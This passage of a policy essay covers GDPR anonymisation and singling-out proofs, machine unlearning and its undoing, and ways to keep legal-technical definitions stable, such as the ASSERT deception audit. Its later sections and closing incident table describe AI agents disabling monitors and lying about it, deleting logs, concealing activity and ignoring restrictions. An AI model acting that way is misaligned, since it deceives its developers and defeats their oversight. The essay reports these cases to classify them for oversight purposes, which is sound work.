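Watkins and colleagues do not identify an employer who kept a discriminatory tool, or dropped a lawful one, because of a toolkit's result. The New York audit results cluster above 0.8, which could mean that employers treat the threshold as a pass mark, but selective publication could also produce this pattern. Better evidence may come from lawsuits over hiring software, such as Derek Mobley's case against the vendor Workday, if internal records show that a company took a ratio above 0.8 to mean its tool was lawful.

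## Anonymity and deletion: a legal test turned into a theorem

The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so it lets a hospital share truly anonymous patient records without consent or any other legal ground. People can often demand that a company delete data that are still personal. Lawyers wrote both rules in general terms, and engineers built methods to satisfy them. Two computer scientists proved that an anonymization method regulators had approved could fail, and the regulators' draft replacement guidance omits that approval. For deletion, engineers still use the word "unlearning" for methods that do quite different things.

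### Singling out and the 2014 guidance

Under Recital 26 of the GDPR, deciding whether a person is identifiable requires considering all the means "reasonably likely to be used, such as singling out". The regulation does not define singling out or mention it anywhere else.

The Article 29 Working Party, an advisory group of European data protection authorities, gave the most detailed explanation of singling out in its *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). The opinion describes it as isolating records that identify an individual in a dataset, which an attacker can do without a name. It cites a study of the movements of 1.5 million people, in which four location points were enough to single out 95% of them.

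Besides singling out, the Working Party considered whether someone could link two records about the same person or infer a fact about them. It rated seven techniques against these three risks and concluded that singling out was no longer a risk with k-anonymity, but only that it "may not" be a risk with differential privacy.

### k-anonymity and differential privacy

Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney introduced k-anonymity in the late 1990s. The publisher of a dataset identifies the quasi-identifiers, details an outsider might already know, such as postcode, age and sex. It then blurs or deletes those details until each record matches at least *k* − 1 others on them. Publishers often set *k* at 5 or 10. The table adapts an example with *k* = 2 from *What a Hybrid Legal-Technical Analysis Teaches Us About Privacy Regulation* (Altman, Cohen and colleagues, 2021).

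| Original postcode, age and sex | Published version | Disease (published unchanged) |
|---|---|---|
| 23456, 55, female | 23456, any age, any sex | COVID |
| 23456, 42, female | 23456, any age, any sex | COVID |
| 13144, 45, female | 131–, forties, any sex | Heart disease |
| 13155, 42, male | 131–, forties, any sex | Hepatitis |

Someone who knows that a woman from postcode 13144 is in the data can't tell which of the last two records is hers. But if she lived in 23456, they would know that she had COVID, because both records in that group list the same disease. The Working Party knew of this weakness and classed it as inference.

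Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, is a requirement on the process that produces the output. The process must involve some randomness, and adding or removing one person's record must barely change the chance of any result. For a process *M*, two datasets *x* and *x′* that differ in one person's record, and any set of results *S*:

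*Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in S]*

A smaller *ε* gives more privacy and less accuracy. Suppose a headteacher wants to know how many pupils qualify for an advanced physics course, and the true number is 28. With *ε* at 0.5, a common method adds random noise to the count, and the result is within about six of the true number 95% of the time. The headteacher might get 31.2. Any given answer is at most 1.65 times as likely with a particular pupil's record in the data as without it. If the headteacher asks a second question with the same *ε*, the two answers together have an *ε* of at most 1.

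### A blind guess at a birthday

*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019; journal version 2020) shows why singling out cannot be adequately defined as using a data release to describe exactly one person in the original dataset.

Take 365 people chosen at random, and someone who has seen no data about them but guesses that exactly one was born on 15 March. If birthdays are spread evenly, each person has a chance *w* of 1/365 of matching. For the guess to be right, one of the *n* people must match and the other *n* − 1 must not:

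*n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1) = 365 × 1/365 × (364/365)^364 ≈ 0.37*

The guess isolates one person about 37% of the time. No anonymisation method can prevent this, because the guesser uses no data. So a law that banned any release after which someone could isolate a person would ban every release.

Cohen and Nissim take account of how rare the description is when they judge an attack. If the test were only whether an attacker can beat 37%, a program that published somebody's complete record 20% of the time would pass. Their example is a person born on 15 March who is vegan, speaks Dutch and is a concert pianist. Suppose one person in a billion fits that description. By the same formula, a blind guess would isolate such a person among the 365 about once in 2.7 million attempts. An attacker who managed it 10% of the time must have learned something from the release.

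They call a yes-or-no description a predicate, and the chance that a random member of the population fits it is its weight. An attacker "predicate singles out" by finding a predicate that isolates one row of the original data much more often than a blind guesser could with a predicate at least as rare. A method is secure if, for every attacker and every very small weight *w*:

*Pr[the attacker isolates a row with a predicate of weight ≤ w] ≤ n × w × (1 − w)^(n−1) + δ*

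Here *δ* is a tiny allowance. At such weights the blind guesser's chance is close to zero, so a secure method must keep the attacker's close to zero too.

### What they proved

k-anonymity does not guarantee this security. Altman and colleagues give a deliberately simple example with 50 passport holders and random nine-digit passport numbers. The publisher sorts the numbers, divides them into groups of ten, and replaces each number with its group's range, from lowest to highest. Every record now looks the same as nine others, so the table is 10-anonymous. But the ends of the five ranges are ten people's real passport numbers.

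A more realistic table lists the dates of each patient's 30 visits to a doctor, blurred into ranges until ten patients share each set. One group's first visit was on 1 January 2017, their second was between 1 and 10 February, and so on. Hardly anyone else in the population fits, so the attacker now has a very rare description of ten people. The attacker then guesses that exactly one of them made the second visit on 1 February. If each of those visits was equally likely to fall on any of the ten days, the guess is right with probability 10 × 1/10 × (9/10)^9, or about 39%. An attacker who hadn't seen the table would almost never isolate anyone with a description this rare.

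This attack requires a table with many quasi-identifiers. A table with only region, age band and sex may describe each group too broadly for the attack to work. But the attack can work even when k-anonymity is applied correctly, and the Working Party made no exception for detailed tables in its verdict.

Differential privacy prevents predicate singling out. The proof uses the idea of overfitting, which means finding a pattern that holds in the dataset but not in the wider population. A description that fits one person in the data and almost nobody elsewhere is an extreme case. Because differential privacy limits how much one record can affect the output, an attacker can't use the output to find such a description. This result supports the method about which the Working Party had been more cautious.

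The headteacher could also publish the exact number of eligible pupils. With 527 pupils there are 528 possible counts, so a blind guess at the count would have at least a 1 in 528 chance of being right. Knowing the count can therefore multiply an attacker's chance of success by at most 528, which leaves a negligible chance negligible. But many exact counts together can be dangerous. The headteacher might find a description that fits only one pupil, then ask how many pupils fit it and have missed at least 15 days. The answer, 1 or 0, reveals whether that pupil has. Further questions could reveal the rest of the pupil's record, even though each count would have passed the test by itself.

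A method that passes may therefore still fail to protect people. Even differential privacy passes with *ε* at 50, a setting that gives almost no protection.

### A necessary condition

Altman and colleagues describe the work as a hybrid legal-technical analysis. It argues that the law requires at least a certain mathematical property, then proves which methods have it.

The argument starts from a legal claim, based on Recital 26 and the official guidance, that a method makes data anonymous only if it prevents singling out. The second claim, about modelling, is that any method preventing singling out in general must also prevent it in a simplified case, where the people in the dataset are an independent random sample and the attacker knows nothing about them beyond the published output and general facts about the population. Real attackers often know more, so the simplification favours the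 method. The theorem is that k-anonymity can fail even in this easier case. Using k-anonymity is therefore not enough to show that data are anonymous, though a careful expert may still produce a safe k-anonymous table.

Only the theorem is certain. A lawyer can dispute the other steps, for example by arguing that the Working Party's verdicts define "singling out", so that it means whatever k-anonymity prevents. Cohen and Nissim reply that the Working Party does not seem to have based its verdicts on any mathematical analysis, and that defining privacy by a technique has worked badly before. Altman and colleagues suspect that the Working Party looked for unique records in the published table, when it should have asked what the table revealed about the original data. This reply is convincing, because a company could pass a uniqueness test by publishing every record twice, and nobody would call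 that anonymous.

Nissim (2021), in *Privacy*, calls such results "legal theorems". The name could mislead, because the mathematics proves only part of the legal conclusion. But Altman and colleagues keep the legal and mathematical concepts apart by calling the first "GDPR singling-out" and the second "predicate singling-out". They contrast this with fairness research, where "disparate impact" became the name of a formula.

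They also drafted legal wording that leaves the value judgements to policymakers. A release would be acceptable if it did not greatly increase the chance of isolating someone, or if both the description and successful isolation were rare enough. They suggest a limit of 5% to 20% for the relative increase and 0.1% to 1% for rarity.

### The 2026 draft guidelines

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) replaced the Working Party in 2018. In July 2026 it adopted draft guidelines to replace the 2014 opinion and took comments until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026). The EDPB does not appear to have adopted a final version.

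The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) omits the old verdict on k-anonymity and, as digidata points out in *Anonymisation After SRB*, does not advise readers when to use k-anonymity or differential privacy. It instead sets three criteria, called No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three are anonymous. Data that fail one may still be anonymous, but the publisher has to investigate further, including whether anyone could use an isolated record to single out a person.

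The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation now usefully separate a unique record from a person whom someone can distinguish and treat differently. McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation* misses this change by treating No Record Isolation as a new name for the old singling-out criterion. Cohen and Nissim also separated isolation from singling out, but used probabilities.

The draft's test for inference uses another idea from this research. To find out whether a conclusion about John Smith comes from his data, one can regenerate the output without his record. If the conclusion follows just as well, it came from facts about the population. Differential privacy relies on almost the same comparison. Altman and colleagues had complained that the 2014 opinion lacked such a baseline and recommended one for inference as well as singling out. It is unclear whether their article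 influenced the EDPB, since the comparison was already standard among privacy researchers.

The repair is incomplete because the EDPB writes that publishers can generally test No Record Isolation on the published data alone, a practice Altman and colleagues warned against. The table of passport ranges would pass this test because each row appears ten times. It would probably fail the other criteria, since anyone with a list of passport holders could look up the ten exposed numbers.

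### Personal data for one company and not another

The legal meaning of "personal data" has also changed. The Working Party thought individual travel records were personal data for everyone as long as anybody still held the raw version. The EU's highest court took a different view in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025.

The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, collected comments from a Spanish bank's shareholders and creditors. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. According to the law firm Legance (2026), Deloitte had no reasonable means of reversing the coding, and the ruling means that the same dataset could be personal data for one organisation but not for another. The SRB still had to inform the shareholders and creditors of who would receive their comments, because the court judged that duty from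 the SRB's position when it collected them.

The EDPB accepts this approach but limits it. A contractor that processes data on a client's behalf must treat the data as personal if the client can identify the people the data describe. Data can also become personal for a company that can't identify anyone itself, if the company is likely to pass the data to someone who could.

The European Commission's proposed GDPR amendments of November 2025, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would also add a test based on each organisation's abilities to the definition of personal data. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged lawmakers to reject this change because it would "significantly narrow the concept of personal data" (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). They objected that it took one element of the *SRB* ruling out of context, according to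 Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*. They also wanted the definition to state what personal data is rather than what it is not, as reported in IAPP's *EU member states leaked digital omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*.

The change has little visible support outside the Commission. A draft that circulated among member states in May 2026 deleted it, according to Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). In July, Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the European Parliament's position, also opposed amending the definition (Tar, 2026, *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker*).

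Cohen and Nissim's theorem is true under any legal definition of anonymity, but its legal consequences depend on which definition applies. Whether a method prevents predicate singling out does not depend on who receives the output. If legal anonymity does depend on the recipient, a k-anonymous table might be anonymous inside a secure research institute but personal data on a public website. The theorem would still be strong evidence against any claim that a product makes all data anonymous for everyone.

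AI models raise the same question, because they can reproduce parts of their training data. In December 2024 the European authorities advised that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For it to be anonymous, the chance that someone could extract a person's data from it, or get that data through ordinary questions, must be insignificant. The 2026 draft adds that a user might get new facts about someone by prompting a model with known ones. If a model is not anonymous, people may be able to demand that its developer erase their data from it.

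### Erasing data from a model

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to erasure, with exceptions. A company can delete a customer's row from a database, but a trained model has no such row, because training adjusts billions of numbers that each reflect many people's data.

Machine unlearning methods are meant to remove the influence of chosen data or knowledge from a trained model. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers often interpret Article 17 as covering models as well as datasets, though this is still disputed. Deleting an entire model because one person objected would be extreme, and regulators have been readier to require deletion when a developer misused a whole collection of data. In 2021 the FTC ordered Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures.

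Bogen and colleagues distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs. The surest way to remove data is to take them out of the training set and retrain the model from scratch, which is often too expensive for a large model. Some methods reduce the cost by making deletion easier from the start, for example by training parts of the model on separate portions of the data so that only one part needs retraining. Others adjust the existing model and come with a mathematical argument that the result is close to a retrained one. Researchers designed most of these methods for classifiers, and they don't transfer easily to models that generate text or images.

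Suppression makes unwanted outputs less likely. Developers can train the model further to avoid a subject, or add a filter that blocks certain answers. Most "unlearning" for generative models is suppression, and the original data may still influence the model. If a law required a company to remove someone's data from a model, suppression would probably not be enough.

Removal has the opposite limitation, because a developer can erase a person's data and she might still reasonably feel that her privacy is no better. Suppose a developer retrains a model without one woman's medical record. A user who supplies her age and address might still get a correct guess about her illness, because the model has learned from data about similar people. By the EDPB's comparison, that guess would not rely on her record.

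In copyright cases, judges have no formula for deciding whether an output is "substantially similar" to a protected work. Bogen and colleagues describe an image model called CommonCanvas, which had no copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse in its training data. It could still generate him because he appeared in people's own photographs. Suppression also leaves the protected material in the system, since a filter has to recognise Spider-Man to block him.

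Both approaches are a poor fit for safety policy. Dangerous knowledge may be spread across many documents that are individually harmless, so it is hard to decide which to remove. Removing too much would also damage the model's knowledge of ordinary biology or chemistry. No change to the model can fully prevent people from misusing answers that look innocent.

### How long unlearning lasts

Developers often test unlearning by asking the model about the subject it should have forgotten. A common benchmark, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. A lower score means the model gives fewer correct answers, but the knowledge may still be in the model.

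In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied unlearning to a set of facts, retrained the model on some of them, and tested it on the others, which it could not have inferred from the ones it relearned. For facts from its original training, the model regained 88% of the accuracy it had before unlearning, so most of the supposedly forgotten facts must have remained in the model.

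Recovery can also be accidental. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. The models kept 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. That figure rose to 83% after routine compression, which stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it can run on cheaper computers. Zora Che and colleagues found in 2025 that 16 steps of further training could undo leading unlearning methods.

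Leaving data out from the start lasts longer than having a model unlearn it afterwards. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of their models' training data. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, far more than models treated with existing unlearning methods. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, so even thorough removal did not control what the models could produce.

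These results matter most for models that anyone can download and retrain. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can stop outsiders from retraining it and keep its filters in place. That may be adequate protection against some harmful outputs, but it isn't erasure.

### Who was misled

In its official guidance, the Working Party wrongly treated k-anonymity, a guarantee about how many published rows look alike, as a guarantee that nobody could single out a person. The passport example disproves this as a general rule, even for a reader who rejects Cohen and Nissim's model.

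The effect on the public is harder to establish, because no release that exposed people has been traced to the verdict. The mistake may also outlast the guidance, because the EDPB does not expect organisations to reassess datasets they judged anonymous under the 2014 opinion, although it recommends periodic checks. Altman and colleagues mention another product, which France's data protection authority had certified as delivering "GDPR-level anonymity" and researchers later showed was vulnerable to attack. That product answered queries instead of publishing k-anonymous tables, so it is evidence that regulators can misjudge such tools, but not that this verdict misled them.

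For deletion, the confusion is so far only a risk. Researchers and policy papers have recommended unlearning as a way to comply with the right to erasure, but no court or regulator appears to have accepted suppressed outputs as proof that a company erased someone's data.

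## Practices that help shared definitions last

European regulators published their mistaken conclusion about k-anonymity in 2014, and the draft that omits it appeared only in 2026. People who write definitions for both lawyers and engineers have tried several ways to prevent such mistakes or correct them sooner. Researchers have tested only a few of these practices, mostly in short experiments, so there is little direct evidence of how well they work when the law, the model or the use changes.

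### Adding a lawyer to the team

Critics of faulty legal software often recommend putting a lawyer on the team that writes it. Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) tested this advice in *Code-ifying the Law*. They gave 15 teams an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code and up to five hours to write a program that would tell people whether bankruptcy could cancel their debts. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists. Each of the other six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience.

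The excerpt lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including debts from fraud and family support such as alimony. Student loans also survive unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Courts agree that each debt needs separate consideration, but they disagree about how to judge undue hardship. Most require debtors to prove that they could not keep a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this will probably continue, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Some courts instead weigh all the circumstances, which is more lenient.

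Only two of the 15 programs, one from each type of team, treated the three kinds of debt correctly. Several teams of computer scientists thought people could escape a fraud debt by taking out a student loan. One participant said that this didn't seem right, but that the text seemed to mean it.

The law students generally described the rule correctly, but much of what they described did not reach the programmer. Most of them wrote an outline or flowchart for their partner to follow. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt, so a user who also had student loans would have learned nothing about them. In half the mixed teams, the law student did not help test the program.

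The teams also handled "undue hardship" very differently.

| What the program did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored it and treated all student debt as permanent | 1 | 0 |
| Repeated the phrase and left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Used a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Replaced it with a stricter, more definite test | 0 | 5 |
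| Told the user to consult a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Legal training helped people notice that the phrase was ambiguous. All the mixed teams noticed, and none of the others did. But the law students believed that a computer needs sharp categories, so most of them made the test harsher than the one courts apply. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who lived above it.

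Fifteen of the 19 computer scientists would have let court clerks use their program to decide cases, but none of the law students would. The two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused. One of these two was on the only mixed team whose program had the right structure. The law student on that team kept returning to the statute, read court decisions aloud, and learned enough about the code to write instructions in a programmer's terms.

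With only one success in six and one in nine, the results are too few to show whether a lawyer reduces this kind of error. The participants were students and recent graduates, and Escher and colleagues warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and years of experience. The study suggests that a lawyer should test the finished program as well as explain the rule at the start.

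Nobody in the experiment had to maintain a program after the law changed. In November 2022, about a year after the trials, the Justice Department issued new guidance on when its lawyers should accept that a student borrower faces undue hardship. A program with the poverty line in its code would have kept giving the old advice until someone who knew both the guidance and the code noticed.

### Glossaries

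An easier remedy is a list of the words that two professions use differently. *Law and AI* (2026), compiled at the London law firm Fieldfisher, gives the legal and data-science meanings of 26 terms side by side. British lawyers use "agent" to mean a person who can change someone else's legal position, for example by making a contract for them. Engineers use it to mean software or a robot that perceives its surroundings and acts to achieve goals. Lawyers use "recall" to mean calling a witness back to testify, while in machine learning it means the share of true cases that a classifier finds.

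A glossary like this can save a new member of a mixed team from some basic misunderstandings, but it doesn't show which meaning applies in a particular document or what follows from it. Someone who looks up "agent" will not find out whether a shopping agent that orders the wrong coffee has committed its user to paying for it, which depends on contract law and on what the user authorised. The glossary also has no entries for intent, deception, harm, explanation or consent. These would be harder to write because people within each field disagree about the terms.

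Glossaries can introduce mistakes too. Fieldfisher's entry for "evidence" contains a definition of sampling bias, apparently copied from the entry for "bias". The firm also borrows definitions from the US standards agency NIST, whose online glossary collects terms from its cybersecurity and privacy publications. The borrowed definition of "training" is about teaching security skills to staff, and the one for "inference" is about working out a person's identity from clues. Both make sense in their original documents, but neither describes what a machine-learning engineer does. The firm's own definitions, printed beside them, are better.

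An entry is more likely to stay useful if it names the document its definition came from and the date, so that readers can check whether the definition has since changed. Fieldfisher links to the sources of most of its borrowed definitions and warns that some of the source glossaries are still being revised.

### Measurement in stages

Separating a definition from the rule for scoring it helps more when something changes. Wallach and colleagues base this separation on a 2001 scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. In their version, the background concept is the broad idea behind a word, the systematised concept is the explicit definition, and the measurement instruments are the rater instructions and scoring rules.

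Separating a definition from how raters apply it makes it easier to find where a measure went wrong. In an example from Wallach et al., a colleague notices that a measure of demeaning language does not cover common slurs. The definition may be too narrow, in which case hiring better raters would not help. If the definition is sound but raters keep misapplying it, clearer instructions may be enough.

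What needs revising depends on what has changed. A new statute may alter the concept, so its definition should be reviewed. A new model may behave in ways that the old test prompts don't bring out, in which case new instruments are needed. If a company wants to use the measure for a different purpose, it has to check both the definition and the instruments.

### A written definition of deception

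*ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to deception by chatbots. ASSERT is a Microsoft tool that records the choices behind a test in a written specification and then runs the test. A language model drafts the definition and scoring rules, and researchers edit them.

They rejected two narrower definitions. One covered only intentional, strategic falsehoods, but nobody can establish intent from a transcript alone. The other covered only plainly false statements about the outside world, so it would have missed misleading omissions, invented sources, and a chatbot's false claims about what it had done.

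They settled on the term "material conversational misrepresentation". Before scoring, the testers designate some facts, documents or logs as the truth. A chatbot misrepresents something if what it conveys conflicts with what they designated, or if it presents something as true, verified or settled without enough support. The misrepresentation is material if correcting it would plausibly change what the user understands, relies on or decides. Intent is irrelevant, and a later correction does not cancel an earlier misrepresentation.

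The OpenAI agent that falsely denied weakening its monitoring probably deceived its user by this definition, as long as the testers treated the system's logs as the truth. Nobody would have to find out what the agent believed, which avoids much of the dispute over scheming. But "deception" also loses part of its ordinary meaning. Fogliato and colleagues say their results support no conclusions about intent, yet they describe the test as a deception audit. A journalist who saw only the score could easily report that a chatbot had lied, so "misrepresentation rate" would be a safer name for it.

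The test combined six prohibited kinds of behaviour with four kinds of conversation, such as one in which the user starts from a false premise. Each combination had five scenarios, making 120 conversations in total. One model played the user, and another judged each transcript against ten criteria. The table gives the share of conversations that each judge found free of violations.

| Chatbot tested | Judged by GPT-5.5 | Judged by Claude Opus 4.7 | Judged by Grok 4.3 |
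|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 80% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 64% | 97% | 99% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 67% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 came first when it was judging, and Opus 4.7 came first with the other two judges, although all three used the same definition and transcripts. Similar scores could also hide disagreement. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score, but of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10.

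The number of criteria matters as well, because a conversation fails if it violates any one of them. Suppose a judge wrongly finds a violation of each criterion with probability *a*, and these errors are independent. With *k* criteria, the share of faultless conversations that fail is:

*1 − (1 − a)^k*

If each criterion independently has a 2% chance of being wrongly marked as failed, about 10% of faultless conversations fail with five criteria and about 18% with ten. A team that split its criteria more finely would report more deception even if the chatbot had not changed.

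A written specification helps people work out why a score moved, although it doesn't make the score stable. When a company updates its model, it can compare the two versions using the same definition, scenarios and judge. When the researchers regenerated the conversations with the same settings, the result for GPT-5.5 varied between 82% and 87%, so a difference of two or three points would mean little. The results also apply only to the conversations the test generates, so a company would need evidence that its customers' conversations are similar before using them to estimate how often its chatbot misleads customers.

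### Longer definitions

Judges might disagree less if the definition settled more of the difficult cases in advance. Berlin and Swanda (2026) tested this for harassment, hate speech and non-violent crime in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. Both work at Cisco, which sells AI security products. They compared one-paragraph definitions with long documents (more than 300 lines for harassment) that list the required elements, exclusions, worked examples and rulings on past disputes.

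Six models used both versions to label real conversations with ChatGPT. With the paragraph, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 disagreed about whether the user intended harassment in about 24 of every 1,000 conversations. With the long document, they disagreed in one of every 1,000. The largest drop in disagreement was 57-fold, between Opus 4.6 and a smaller version of GPT-5.4. For hate speech, the drops were sometimes too small to distinguish from chance.

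People had more trouble than models with the long documents. On a separate set of 392 test conversations, three human annotators disagreed about non-violent crime in 30.1% of cases, compared with 8.4% for three models using the same document. Many annotators did not flag requests for pirated films, although the document lists piracy as a crime. The gap was much smaller for harassment, at 4.3% against 3.8%. A definition that people struggle to apply may suit an automated filter, but it is less suitable as a shared definition for lawyers, engineers and customers.

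Agreement also doesn't show that a definition is right. Models would agree perfectly on a definition of harassment that excluded everything, and Berlin and Swanda attribute much of the improvement to explicit exclusions. Their first harassment document, which excluded political criticism of public figures, missed 65% of the test cases that people had labelled as harassment, including 17 requests to invent defamatory claims about named politicians. A later version still missed 48%.

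The method's main advantage over time is that it includes a procedure for revising the document. When models from different companies disagree about a conversation, an AI tool traces the dispute to a passage in the document and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects. Most of the suggestions were useful, but some conflicted with earlier rulings. The documents also label a user's intent separately from the content that appears, which helps when the labels are put to a different use. A company could block abusive text in a public chatbot whatever the user intended, and record abusive requests in an office system even when the model refused them.

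### When a model settles the meaning

In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) worry that a language model will choose one meaning of a contested term and present it as the only one. They treat disagreement between models as a possible sign that a question has more than one reasonable answer. "Harmful" is ambiguous because it could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. It is also vague, because even if it means only emotional harm, there is no clear point at which distress becomes harm. A longer definition can resolve the ambiguity and still leave borderline cases for the model to decide.

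In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to find library books that depicted "sex acts", which a new state law prohibited. The district could not have learned from a yes or no answer that people could reasonably disagree about a borderline book such as the Bible. In an insurance dispute, the US appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping". Unlike a chatbot, a judge who chooses between two meanings has to give reasons that others can challenge on appeal. Little depended on the chatbots' answers, because Newsom described the experiment in a separate opinion and the court decided the dispute on another ground.

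Gur-Arieh and colleagues offer examples and arguments but do not measure how often this causes harm. Their objection still applies to any method that rewrites a rule until all the models agree, since the agreement may hide a choice between defensible values. Berlin and Swanda partly address it by having a person approve each ruling. But they do not publish their documents, which contain detailed descriptions of harmful behaviour, so people whose messages a filter blocks cannot see or dispute the rulings.

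One compromise is to use a model to find difficult cases but not to decide them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a system that checks each case against several paraphrases of the same policy. If the verdicts differ, the system sends the case to the people who write the policy. This would have suited the Iowa district, where librarians could have reviewed the books on which the answers varied.

### Leaving a term vague

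Some legal theorists think that lawmakers should leave certain terms open. H. L. A. Hart argued that legislators can't foresee every situation, so a rule that settles all cases in advance will settle some of them badly. In 1992 the legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued that a precise rule takes more work to write, while a vague standard such as "reasonable care" takes more work each time someone applies it. A precise rule is therefore better when the same situation arises often, and a standard is better for rare and varied events.

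Vagueness can also make people think. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin defends some vagueness, or "fog," in the law. According to Gur-Arieh and colleagues, she cites evidence that removing some road signs and markings can reduce speeds and accidents, because drivers pay more attention to one another. Precise limits can have the opposite effect because people can see how much they can get away with. An employer may aim for a ratio just above 0.8, and a developer may stop training just below a legal threshold. Open wording also lets people cooperate when they can't agree on details, which is why diplomats sometimes prefer it.

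Vague laws can be unfair to the people who have to obey them. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because it gave too little notice of which crimes would lead to a longer sentence. Vague terms work best when courts or agencies gradually clarify them in public. Published judgments have clarified "reasonable care" over many years. SB 53's "deceptive techniques" has no similar process so far, since companies interpret the term themselves and their reports are confidential. California could reduce this uncertainty by publishing examples of incidents that do and don't qualify, without trying to define deception exhaustively.

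### Review clauses

Lawmakers can also write a precise definition and arrange to revise it. California's SB 53 requires a yearly review of what counts as a frontier model or developer. The first report is due by 1 January 2027, and the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page asked for public comments on it before 1 June 2026. The department must consider whether companies can tell before training that a definition will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can check the result.

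The department can only make recommendations to the legislature, according to Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*. Earlier proposals went further. The California Legislature's *SB 1047*, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have directed an agency to update the definition of a covered model by regulation each year. A draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General adjust which developers the act covered, but legislators removed that power, according to a California Assembly analysis.

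The EU AI Act lets the European Commission adjust which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk and so need stricter controls. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The Commission can change that number as technology improves, although the European Parliament or the Council can block the change. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and a company whose model exceeds it can argue that the model does not pose systemic risk.

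These powers are useful because the amount of computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. If the computation needed to reach a given ability halved each year, after two years developers could match a model at SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations with 2.5 × 10²⁵. The act would not cover the new model, even if it were just as dangerous. The legislature acknowledged in its findings, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), that models behind the frontier, or from smaller companies, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation.

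However, frequent revision makes planning harder. A developer might begin a long training run expecting to use 7 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below the EU's threshold. If the Commission then lowered the threshold to 5 × 10²⁴, the developer would have duties it had not budgeted for. The Commission could apply a new threshold only to training that starts after a certain date, but some capable models would then be exempt from the stricter rules.

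California's process gives companies more certainty, since they can follow a bill through the legislature, but the definition may be out of date for longer. The EU's approach seems better for a number that depends on fast-moving technology, provided companies get enough notice. There is less reason to let an agency freely redefine a word such as "deceptive", because a new meaning could change the purpose of the law as well as its reach.

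### A worked procedure for one term

Suppose a developer wants its engineers to know which incidents to send to its lawyers for a possible report under SB 53. The engineers can't be expected to decide what "deceptive techniques" means, so the company needs a working definition.

It should first write down the purpose, which is to start an investigation quickly. A false alarm might cost a lawyer an hour, while a missed incident could mean breaking the law. The definition can therefore be broader than the statute. The company might call the thing it is looking for an "oversight misreport":

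*A model gives its developer a false or misleading account of its own actions, abilities or monitoring, in words or by altering records, and an accurate account would have changed what a supervisor did.*

The next step is to list which of the statute's conditions this definition keeps and which it drops. It keeps the requirement that the developer is the one misled. The company would also keep the exception for tests designed to elicit deception, since researchers already record those results. The definition drops the conditions about intent and catastrophic risk and leaves both to the lawyers. The list keeps the legal and technical terms separate, as the hybrid legal-technical work on anonymity did with its legal and mathematical terms. The unfamiliar name also makes people less likely to quote the number of misreports as the number of times a model lied.

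A lawyer, an engineer and a member of the monitoring team should then apply the definition to some borderline cases separately before comparing answers.

| Incident | Send it to the lawyers? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An agent turns off its monitor and denies it | Yes | The account of its monitoring is false |
| An agent deletes a log entry without writing anything to its user | Yes | Altering records counts |
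| An agent misreads a result and reports that a safety check passed | Yes | A mistake can mislead a supervisor too |
| A model conceals its activity during a test of hacking skill | Yes | The test was not designed to elicit deception |
| An agent openly ignores a restriction | No, but report it as a control failure | It has not misreported anything |
| A chatbot lies to a customer on its operator's instructions | No | The developer is not the one misled |

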